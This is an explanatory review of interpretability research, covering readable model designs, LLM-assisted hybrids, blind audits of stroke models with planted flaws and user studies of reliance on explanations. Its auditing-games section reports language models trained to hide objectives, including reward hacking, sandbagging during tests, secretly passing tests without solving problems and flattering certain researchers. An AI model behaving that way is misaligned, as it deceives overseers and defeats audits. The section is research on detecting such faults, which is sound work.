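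The comparison with transformers concerned performance. Dragon Hatchling roughly matched GPT-2-type transformers on language and translation tasks, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters and with the same training data. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this doesn't show that the design could match a current LLM. Kosowski and colleagues call interpretability an inherent feature of the architecture, but their experiment supports only the claim that some of its connections track recognisable concepts.

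### Networks made of curves

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has a learned curve on each connection, where an ordinary network has a single number. The survey by Gao and colleagues gives the basic form for $n$ inputs as

$$s_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_{ij}(x_i), \qquad F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{2n+1} h_j(s_j)$$

Each inner curve $g_{ij}$ acts on one input, and each outer curve $h_j$ acts on a sum $s_j$ of the results. An additive model stops after one sum, so without pair terms it can't multiply two inputs. A KAN can, because

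$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$$

The inner curves here are straight lines and the outer ones are parabolas. Anyone who plotted them could work out that the network multiplies its inputs. Software can sometimes reduce a trained KAN to a short formula like this one.

Larger KANs are much harder to read. The basic form would have 4,278 inner curves and 93 outer ones with the 46 inputs of the pneumonia model. Age would enter all 93 sums, so a doctor could no longer judge its effect from a single graph.

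KANs may also perform worse as they grow. Gao and colleagues cite Hou and others (2025), who found that KANs often needed much more computation, trained less stably and did worse than standard MLPs when the model or the number of inputs was large. Sohail's *On Training of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) also reports unstable training, but concludes that KANs are an effective alternative to MLPs on data with many inputs.

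A theorem may help explain why results differ. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that, in the worst case, the number of coefficients a standard KAN needs for a given high accuracy grows at least exponentially with the number of inputs. If each extra input doubled that number, for example, ten more inputs would multiply it by 1,024. In their experiments, though, KANs had a strong advantage when each nonlinear part of the target depended on only one input. Additive models already suit such targets, so a hospital would have little reason to prefer a KAN for them.

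### Deriving an answer from written rules

A symbolic system applies explicit rules to stated facts. In 1986 a team at Imperial College London published a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program. In simplified form, such a program might reason about an invented person, Ana, as follows:

1. Fact: Ana was born in the UK in 1990.
2. Fact: At the time, her mother was ordinarily resident in the UK, with no time limit on her stay.
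3. Rule: A person who is ordinarily resident with no time limit is settled. Ana's mother was therefore settled.
4. Rule: A child born in the UK to a settled parent is a British citizen. Ana was therefore a citizen at birth.

A symbolic system computes its answer by deriving it from facts and rules. Anyone who accepts those facts and rules has to accept the answer, and a lawyer can dispute any line of the derivation. An LLM's chain of thought can look much the same, but it may leave out what determined the answer.

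Checking one derivation is much easier than checking the rules behind all of them. The Act makes an exception for some foreign diplomats, among others. If the programmers had forgotten that exception, a diplomat's child would get a derivation that looked just as sound as Ana's. Reading the rules one at a time isn't enough, because they interact, and a set of 1,000 rules contains 499,500 pairs that might conflict. Software can search for contradictions, but that wouldn't reveal a missing exception, because the remaining rules can still be consistent with each other.

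The facts entered into the program can also be wrong. If Ana's mother spent half of each year abroad, a lawyer might have to argue over whether she was "ordinarily resident", but the program needs a yes or a no. If a clerk enters "yes", the program carries out the remaining steps even if the clerk was wrong.

### When an LLM writes the rules or the proof

An LLM can translate a clinical guideline into a program or a set of rules. If people review the result and a hospital then runs it without the LLM, the LLM's opacity matters much less, because the LLM plays no part in decisions about patients. An LLM can also write a formal proof that a program does what its specification requires, as engineers do for some aircraft software. A proof checker then tests every step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an LLM wrote a valid proof.

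The checker can't verify that the specification matches what people meant. Suppose a guideline requires doctors to halve a drug's dose if the patient's kidney filtration rate has been below 30 for three months, and the LLM leaves the three months out of the specification. A valid proof could then establish that the program halves the dose after a single low reading, and a patient whose kidneys had recovered within days might get too little of the drug. But the mistake is in one line of the specification, so a pharmacist who compares that line with the guideline can find it without understanding the LLM or the proof.

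### An LLM that fills in a score

When the facts are in free text, a hospital may need an LLM for every patient. For example, it might use one to read notes and fill in the qSOFA score, which gives one point each for a breathing rate of at least 22 a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and an altered mental state. An alarm would sound when a patient has at least two of these signs.

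In an invented note, a patient is "alert and oriented" at 9 a.m., with a breathing rate of 18 and blood pressure of 128/76. At 3 p.m. her breathing rate is 24 and her blood pressure is 96/58, and her daughter says she is "not herself".

| Sign | Supported by the note at 3 p.m. | LLM's entry | Evidence the LLM cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | Yes | Yes | Breathing rate 24 |
| Low blood pressure | Yes | No | Blood pressure 128/76 |
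| Altered mental state | Probably | No | "Alert and oriented" |
| Score | 2 or 3 | 1 | |

The alarm does not go off. The score is the correct sum of its inputs, and a doctor who sees only those inputs has no reason to doubt them, since a patient can breathe fast and still have normal blood pressure and a clear mind.

Citations to the evidence would let the doctor catch a made-up reading, because it would not be in the note. They help less here because both mistaken entries rest on real passages from the morning. The doctor would have to notice the time of those passages and then read the rest of the note to find what the LLM had missed. Citations could not reveal that a nurse had miscopied a reading, or that staff had seen a sign but not recorded it.

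Some errors show up only across many patients. If the LLM missed confusion more often when staff had spoken to the patient through an interpreter, each completed score would still look normal. To detect this, the hospital would have to ask clinicians to make their own entries from a sample of the same notes, then compare them with the LLM's for different groups of patients. Longer lists of inputs also leave more room for mistakes, as with the COMPAS form. If each entry had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 37% of patients would have at least one wrong entry among the pneumonia model's 46 inputs. Many of these errors wouldn't change the decision, so the hospital should also count how often they make the final alarm wrong.

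Even so, the hybrid is easier to check than an LLM that estimates the risk directly, because a nurse can look up whether the latest blood pressure was 96. There is no record to confirm that one patient's risk of sepsis was 24%.

### A readable model of an LLM's answers

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus*, tested a hybrid that analyses large collections of documents. One LLM writes multiple-choice questions, and another answers them for each document. A statistical model then finds a few typical patterns of answers, which the researchers call narratives. The probability that document $i$ gives answer $a$ to question $q$ is

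$$P(y_{iq} = a) = \sum_k g_{ik}\, \Omega^{(q)}_{ak}$$

where $g_{ik}$ is the share of narrative $k$ in the document and $\Omega^{(q)}_{ak}$ is the probability of that answer under the narrative. Suppose "yes, the war was justified" has a probability of 10% under an anti-war narrative and 90% under a pro-war one. For a speech that is three-quarters anti-war and one-quarter pro-war, the model predicts "yes" with a probability of 30%. Anyone can check that sum and read the typical answers that make up each narrative.

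The researchers applied the system to speeches at the UN General Assembly from 2002 to 2007. It selected the 200 speeches most relevant to the Iraq War, and the LLM answered 47 questions about each. One narrative opposed the war, one supported it and one didn't address it. The supporting narrative was most prominent among countries in the US-led coalition, and most countries with the opposing narrative were outside the coalition. This matches the historical record, which is some evidence that the labels describe the narratives accurately. The system did less well on machine-learning papers, where an LLM rated two of the five narratives only 1 and 2 out of 5 for coherence.

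The readable model also depends on the steps before it. When the researchers repeated the analysis on Chinese versions of the speeches, only 117 of the 200 selected speeches were the same, though the overall pattern was similar. They also asked the LLM to justify one of its answers for speeches from four countries, but such a justification can be as unfaithful as a chain of thought.

In another test, the model used the LLM's answers on 100 speeches to predict its answers on the rest. The predicted probabilities were reasonably accurate. Answers given a probability of about 65% were correct about 65% of the time. But "correct" meant matching the LLM's answer, so if the LLM consistently misread a diplomatic phrase, a model that reproduced the misreading would count as accurate. Bai and colleagues call the combination a "transparent reasoning system" and name law among its possible future uses.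 Before relying on it there, lawyers would need to answer the same questions about a sample of the documents and check how often the LLM's answers differed from theirs.

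## Blind tests in which inspectors look for planted faults

Developers have shown that people can read parts of AXIOM and Dragon Hatchling, but not that anyone would catch a fault by doing so. A blind test checks this directly. One team plants a fault in a model, and an inspector who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. With black-box access, the inspector can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also includes the model's weights and activations. Because the first team knows what it planted, it can count the faults the inspector finds, the faults the inspector misses, and the false alarms.

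### Why a convincing explanation is a weaker test

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on birds pasted onto a sky and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. The classifier learned to recognise the backgrounds, and gave the expected label for 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them. Heat maps of the pixels that mattered to its predictions correctly highlighted the background.

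The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for dog-breed classifiers and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend each one for sale. A classifier that relied on backgrounds had a median rating of 2 or 3, depending on the type of heat map, compared with 3 or 4 for a normal one. Most testers noticed that the heat map highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the classifier anyway. The testers rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because its predictions looked wrong.

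Written explanations can hide errors too. A natural language autoencoder describes an LLM's activations in words. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated scorer always ranked the true description of an activation above descriptions of other activations. But it ranked the true description above fluent versions containing false claims only 56–64% of the time, where chance is 50%. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested descriptions of this kind on practical tasks, such as detecting whether a hint had misled a model. Results improved early in the autoencoder's training, but further training sometimes made them worse.

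### Twenty-four flaws in stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a blind test with data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained four types of model on 25 facts recorded when each patient joined, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Two types were readable: a logistic regression and an explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model with pair terms like the one for pneumonia. The other two were a neural network and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many decision trees. One model of each type predicted death within six months, and another predicted death or dependency. All eight were about equally accurate.

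Liu and Yang made three flawed copies of each model by adding a function $\delta$ to its log odds:

$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x)$$

In one copy, $\delta$ was −1 for a subgroup, such as women who had lost half their field of vision. If the original model predicted a 50% risk of death for one of these women, the flawed copy predicted 27%. Another copy reversed the effect of an established risk factor, so drowsiness, for example, lowered the predicted risk. The third had an abrupt step, such as a jump in risk above the age of 69. With the eight originals, there were 32 models.

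The inspector, GPT-6 Astra, could write code to query a model about any invented patients but couldn't see inside the model. Astra had to write a formula that imitated the model and list the model's problems. The prompt included the three kinds of problem but contained no mention that anyone had planted one. Astra inspected every model three times, and a program graded the answers using rules Liu and Yang had fixed in advance.

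Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model either all found the flaw or all missed it, so Astra found 23 of the 24 flaws, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the success rate. It listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

A script that used no LLM found all 24. Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of fault when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors, which Astra had to supply for itself. A hospital that knows what kinds of fault to look for may therefore not need an LLM to find them.

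The flaw Astra missed was in a logistic regression, the most readable type of model. It reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, the smallest effect Liu and Yang reversed (0.29 in log odds). Astra could have measured the effect by comparing two invented patients who differed only in that input. Liu and Yang added the flaw in the software that returned the predictions. If they had put it in the formula, a person reading the formula would have seen a minus sign.

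Astra found the other seven reversals without being told the risk factor. An inspector might therefore find a pattern like the asthma one in an opaque model without already suspecting it, which weakens one argument for readable models.

### Real steps that failed the check

Astra reported 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them against the models. A subgroup or step passed if it shifted the log odds by at least 0.25 in the reported direction, and a reversed risk factor passed if its average effect was negative. A report that matched the planted flaw also passed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of reports to fail, but 60% did.

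After seeing these results, Liu and Yang sorted the 655 failures into three groups. In 412 cases, the model did what Astra had reported and the effect was at least half the stated size, but it was below 0.25. All but three of these were steps. Another 79 reports held for at least 5% of patients, but not on average. Liu and Yang couldn't find what the remaining 164 reports described. These made up 15% of all checkable reports.

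Most of the failures were therefore real but small. A step of 0.1, for example, would change a 50% risk to 52.5%. This breakdown is less reliable than the 60% figure, because Liu and Yang chose its thresholds after reading the replies.

Long lists of small problems still make an inspector less useful. Astra listed an average of 17 problems per run on the original models and 10 on the flawed copies. It reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on original models, and in 11 of those the first problem listed could not be found in the model. A hospital therefore can't conclude much from Astra's reports alone. It has to check each reported problem, which a program can do with further queries.

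### Which models were easiest to describe

Liu and Yang also measured how well Astra's formulas imitated the models. An $R^2$ of 1 means a formula reproduces all the variation in a model's log odds.

| Model type | Mean $R^2$ | Average error in log odds | Problems reported per run | Runs that found the planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.010 | 1.5 | 15 of 18 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.085 | 22.5 | 18 of 18 |
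| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.141 | 19.0 | 18 of 18 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.269 | 4.1 | 18 of 18 |

Flaws were no easier to find in the readable models, even though those models were easier to describe. One reason may be that most flaws were large. An error of 0.269 would change a 50% risk to about 57%, so a small flaw could go unnoticed in a description of the neural network but stand out in one of the logistic regression. The boosting machine and the trees produced the most reports because their predictions change in steps by design.

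Astra's formulas were also long, with a median of 128 terms. A program can use such a formula to predict the model's output, but it is too long for a doctor to keep in mind. An analyst's formula with 42 terms had a mean $R^2$ of 0.959 across all the models, compared with 0.976 for Astra's.

Access to the weights made almost no difference. For the two original neural networks, the mean $R^2$ was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without. An earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), found a similar result on simulated patients. When Astra could run code, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and did equally well without the weights. When it had to read the weights without running code, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights.

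One fault in that study came from the training data, as many natural faults do. Liu and Yang under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, and the network learned to predict too few deaths in that group. Astra identified the group in all six runs where it could use code, including three where it had no access to the weights.

If these results hold for real products, a company could keep its weights secret and still allow a useful audit. With query access to COMPAS, Glenn Rodríguez could have changed the disputed answer on his form and seen the effect on his score.

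### What 25 named inputs make possible

In the stroke models, 21 of the inputs are yes-or-no facts. At most 1,561 groups of patients can be defined by one, two or three of these facts being true, so a program can check every group. An inspector can also change one fact, hold the other 24 inputs fixed and measure the effect. A report such as "the model underestimates risk in women with this visual problem" can be tested directly.

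An LLM that reads doctors' notes has no such list of inputs. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Changing "not herself" to "confused" might alter the tone as well as the medical meaning, and an inspector would have to decide which change affected the answer. The output may also be a letter instead of a number, so a program can't subtract one answer from another.

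Inspectors can test an LLM on invented patients described by a fixed set of facts, as Han and colleagues did for kidney function. But this test would miss a fault that depends on a phrase or situation outside that set.

### When the model gives a false reason

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses 720 small language models with known hidden rules to test whether looking inside a model helps when its stated reasons are unreliable. Each model learned to answer yes or no from ten named facts, such as a car's colour and horsepower when deciding whether to buy it. The hidden rule used one to four of these facts. Some models learned to state the true rule as their reason, some learned to state a false rule based on irrelevant facts, and the rest were not trained to give reasons.

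An inspecting LLM received ten randomly chosen cases with the model's answers and tried to work out the rule behind them. A second LLM then used the proposed rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other cases. In some tests the inspecting LLM also received the model's stated reasons or the output of one method for examining the model's internals.

An internal method can help only if it provides information that the inspector doesn't already have. Zhong and colleagues express this as a limit on the best possible gain in accuracy:

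$$\mathrm{gain} \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here $Y$ is the model's answer to a new case $X$, $W$ is the internal method's output, $D$ is the set of ten answered cases, and $V$ is the stated reason. $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ beyond what the inspector could learn from $X$, $D$ and $V$. If $I$ is zero, the method can't help, and if it is 0.02, the gain is at most ten percentage points.

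The average accuracy of the predictions was:

| What the inspector saw besides the ten cases | Models with no training in reasons | Models that state the true rule | Models that state a false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
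| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

True reasons improved the predictions more than any internal method did, and false ones made them slightly worse. Relevance patching, which estimates how strongly each fact pushes the model towards yes or no, helped in all three groups. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but no more than 2.3% for autoencoder features and other methods not based on similar calculations. Like probes, the latter can detect that a model represents a car's colour without showing whether the colour affects its decision.

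Even with the best method, every inspector's predictions were only 57–61% accurate, close to guessing, when the rule used four facts. Relevance patching still helped the inspectors identify the right facts, but they had trouble finding the exact cut-offs.

Differences in how inspectors could query the models may explain why access to internals helped in Pando but added almost nothing in the stroke study. Astra chose its own queries and could run many of them, while Pando's inspectors had ten random cases. In Pando's groups without true reasons, relevance patching improved accuracy by about ten points when inspectors had only three cases, and by less as they saw more. Internal access therefore seems most useful when queries are scarce or an inspector doesn't know which ones to try.

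### Auditing games with hidden objectives

An auditing game applies the same design to a model's broader behaviour. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate the model. The objective was reward hacking, which means scoring well by the measure used in training without doing what the developers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered it.

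A later game included harmless models designed to cause false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which hid some of their ability during tests. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The inspecting team spent up to 160 hours on the models and classified only one of the five correctly, wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. In a second phase, the inspectors could also train the models, which can bring out hidden ability. They then classified two correctly, the same number they would have got right by flagging every model.

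Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an LLM as the inspector. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to disclose it. The inspector could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. This is a generous standard, because it allows up to nine wrong guesses.

With ordinary chat alone, the inspector succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tool, which used another LLM to write varied openings for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internals helped with some models and hurt with others, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The inspector rarely discovered this by chatting because it had no reason to claim to work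 there.

An inspector can also fail to make good use of the evidence a tool provides. For example, one model secretly wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. An autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming competitions, but the inspector then asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. The same could happen with a readable design, since an inspector who knows a concept's name may still not know what to test next.

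None of these games included a language model that developers had built to be readable. Researchers could test the claim made for Steerling-8B, for instance, by planting the same faults in it and in an ordinary model of similar ability, then giving inspectors the same amount of time with each.

### How planted faults differ from natural ones

The way researchers plant a fault can make it easier to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. They compared each model's activations before and after this training, using ordinary text unrelated to the subject. Given these differences, an inspecting LLM identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Without them, it succeeded in only 39%, even with ten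 times as many queries.

Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left few or no such traces. A method can therefore pass a blind test by detecting traces of how researchers planted a fault, yet miss a similar fault that developed naturally. Mixing unrelated text into the training used to plant the fault mostly removed the traces but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) likewise argues that a planted clue should look natural and be easy enough for the model to learn.

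In AuditBench, success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The inspector succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs when the models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. The average was 22.2% when they had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the success rate for natural faults.

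The stroke study's 96% has similar limits. It applies to large flaws of three kinds that the prompt had described, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how many flaws a new model contains or whether an inspector would find a fourth kind. Failure on planted faults can be more informative. Zhong and colleagues argue that if a method does poorly on Pando's simple rules and named facts, it is unlikely to solve harder problems in practice. But a poor result is weaker evidence when the team planting the faults deliberately made them hard to find, as in the game run by Taylor and colleagues.

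Natural faults can serve as tests if researchers know the correct answers from another source. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese language models that developers had trained to censor political topics. The models often gave false answers about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answered correctly, so they had the relevant knowledge. The researchers checked answers to 90 questions against more than 1,500 facts. Asking a model to judge its own answers detected falsehoods almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Several methods made the answers more truthful, but none eliminated the false ones.

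## Experiments on what people do with a transparent model

Most people who use a model in high-stakes work look at its output and at the patient, defendant or loan application, then decide what to do. They are not inspecting the model for faults. A readable model should help them follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls accepting incorrect advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance". Overall accuracy can hide both. If a model is right 90% of the time, a doctor who always accepts its advice will also be right 90% of the time, but will have over-relied on it in every case it got wrong.

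### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether seeing inside a model helps. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and preregistered them, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

Participants recruited online estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. Some people got a model that used only two of these facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others got one that used all eight. Half of the people with each model could see its formula, which made four groups. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments, so these groups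 differed only in how the model looked to them. A fifth group had no model.

The two-input formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, a figure from an earlier version of the paper (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018).

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then assessed twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. On the ten ordinary apartments, which sold for about $1.2 million on average, the results were:

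| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between their estimate and the model's | Error in their estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
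| No model | n/a | n/a | $331,000 |

People predicted the outputs of the small visible model much better than those of any other. This ability is what Lipton calls simulatability, measured here in real users. People who saw the longer formula, with eight inputs, made the worst predictions of all, which supports Lipton's point that a readable form doesn't guarantee a readable model.

People who understood the small model followed it no more closely than others followed the hidden eight-input model. Following it more closely would have reduced their errors, since the model was more accurate than they were. Having a model cut the average error by roughly $100,000, but seeing how it worked did not reduce it further. A second experiment with 750 people and prices divided by ten gave much the same results.

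### When the formula was badly wrong

The last two apartments were unusual. The researchers invented one of them, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, though few buyers would pay that much. People who could see the formula could have spotted the problem, and the researchers expected them to correct it better than people who couldn't.

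In both experiments, people who could see the model's formula corrected its inflated price less than people who couldn't. The invented apartment has no true price, so this result depends on the researchers' judgement that the model overpriced it. But the other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, and people who could see the formula made larger errors there too. People with no model did better than either group.

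Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two causes. One was information overload, since the numbers in the formula may have distracted participants from the apartment. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Participants had just written down their guess at the model's prediction, and those who understood the formula would have guessed high.

The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, changed the order. People priced all twelve apartments before they saw any model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

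$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ is the revised one and $m$ is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.1 million has a weight of 0.25. The small visible model again had no more influence than the large hidden one. This time, people who saw a formula were no worse than the others at correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

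The fourth experiment tested a remedy on 800 people. It used only the two-input model and dropped the step in which people guessed its prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. Half the participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their average estimates were:

| Apartment and condition | Formula visible | Formula hidden |
|---|---|---|
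| Three bathrooms, 726 sq ft, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Three bathrooms, 726 sq ft, warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| Three bathrooms, 350 sq ft, no warning | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| Three bathrooms, 350 sq ft, warning | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without a warning, seeing the formula again kept people about $110,000 closer to the inflated price, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole cause. With a warning, the difference disappeared for the first apartment and was no longer statistically significant for the second. This fits the overload account, but the researchers didn't measure what people looked at, and the warning also told participants which facts were odd.

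In practice, this remedy works only when software can recognise an unusual case, and here the researchers had picked the cases themselves. A pneumonia patient with asthma isn't unusual, so such a warning would probably not have stopped a doctor from following the asthma rule.

The participants were also members of the public doing a short online task. They earned a flat fee however careful their estimates were, so they had less reason to check the model than a doctor or a lender has.

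### Clinicians with biased advice

Jabbour and colleagues ran a similar test on clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice came from a standard model, and some came from models deliberately biased to, for example, predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map on the chest X-ray.

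On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Standard advice raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat-map explanations and 4.4 with them. Biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of that loss (calculated before rounding), with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. This result is consistent with a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave the clinicians less accurate than they were without advice.

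The study used written cases rather than real patients, and heat maps are post hoc explanations. The result is evidence that professionals also over-rely on bad advice, but it doesn't show how they would have used a readable model. A point score that gave three points for being over 80 would have made the bias visible, but the apartment experiments are a reason not to assume that the clinicians would have acted on it.

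### When people bother to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by it. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much less work than solving the problem from scratch.

In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, explanations made little difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers, since people could check the answers without them. In hard mazes, where checking without an explanation took a lot of work, explanations reduced this over-reliance. Explanations that were harder to understand helped less, and the money at stake also affected how much people over-relied on the AI.

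This helps explain why other experiments found no benefit. A person can see at once whether a wall blocks a suggested path through a maze. But a doctor who sees that a patient's age added 0.35 to a pneumonia score can confirm the age and the sum, not whether the patient will die. Checking becomes easier when an explanation points to something the user can look up, such as the blood pressure reading behind a sepsis alarm.

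Results across the wider literature are mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance by what people did. The interventions, which included explanations, improved reliance in seven experiments, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Rules against weights

A designer who chooses a readable model still has to choose its form. In *Rules or Weights*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared a decision tree, a table of weights, and a hybrid of the two. In the main study, 340 people completed 27,600 trials in which they either predicted an AI's output or changed one input to reverse it. The AI was a small neural network that used six facts about each item to classify wines by quality or mushrooms as edible or poisonous.

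Neither form was better overall. Weights helped more with the wines, whose inputs had roughly additive effects, and rules helped more with the mushrooms, whose inputs didn't. Rules were also harder to remember than to read, so people's predictions became less accurate when the tree was no longer on the screen. That matters for a nurse who learns a rule in training and applies it from memory at the bedside. People found it harder to work out which change to the inputs would reverse an output than to predict the output.

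Before the main study, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud as they worked. Some multiplied values by their weights, usually roughly and only for the largest terms. Others ignored the sizes of the weights and judged by whether an input looked high or low and which way it pushed the result. With the tree, students followed the branches, but when working from memory they sometimes recalled the wrong threshold. Users can therefore get the wrong answer from a model that is simulatable by Lipton's definition, because they don't carry out the calculation it permits.

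The explanations in this study approximated the neural network and weren't part of it. The tasks measured whether people understood the AI, and didn't require them to decide whether to eat the mushroom. In the apartment experiments, people who were better able to predict the model didn't make better decisions as a result, so rules and weights could rank differently if the study had measured decisions.

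### More confidence without more accuracy

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) did measure decisions, in a study of Shapley values, a popular way to divide a model's score among its inputs. Suppose a model's fraud score for a payment is 10% given no information, 30% given only the amount, 20% given only the country, and 60% given both. The amount raises the score by 20 points if it is added before the country and by 40 if it is added after it, so its Shapley value is the average, 30 points. The country's is 20, and the two values account for the whole rise from 10% to 60%.

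The result depends on how the software replaces an input the model doesn't know. It could replace a missing amount with zero, the average, or amounts from similar payments. The researchers compared eight such variants with a condition that had no explanation. Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. They saw the model's score and a chart of the four most important inputs, then decided whether the case was a risk.

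No variant reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times those without an explanation, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Three variants clearly raised confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.49 to 1.58. People found a different variant clearest, and standard technical measures of explanation quality didn't predict what people found clear.

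Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people trust a system more than its performance deserves. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a worrying sign of this bias, but doesn't prove that people accepted more wrong scores. The accuracy finding is also less precise than one might expect from the number of reviews. For a typical variant, the uncertainty range runs from about 30% lower odds of a correct decision with an explanation to 50% higher. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from about 74% to 86% of the time with one. The rise in confidence was close to zero for some variants, although the paper's abstract describes it as consistent.

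### What an explanation is worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that an explanation should be judged by how much it improves a particular decision. They start with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often every combination of facts goes with every outcome. If $V$ is the information available, $a$ an action, $s$ the true state and $u$ the score for taking that action in that state, the best achievable average score is

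$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid V=v]\right]$$

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing to this score if the decision-maker already has the case's features and the model's prediction. Software computes the explanation from those two things, so the explanation can't contain any new information about the patient. It can therefore help only because people don't use all the information they already have.

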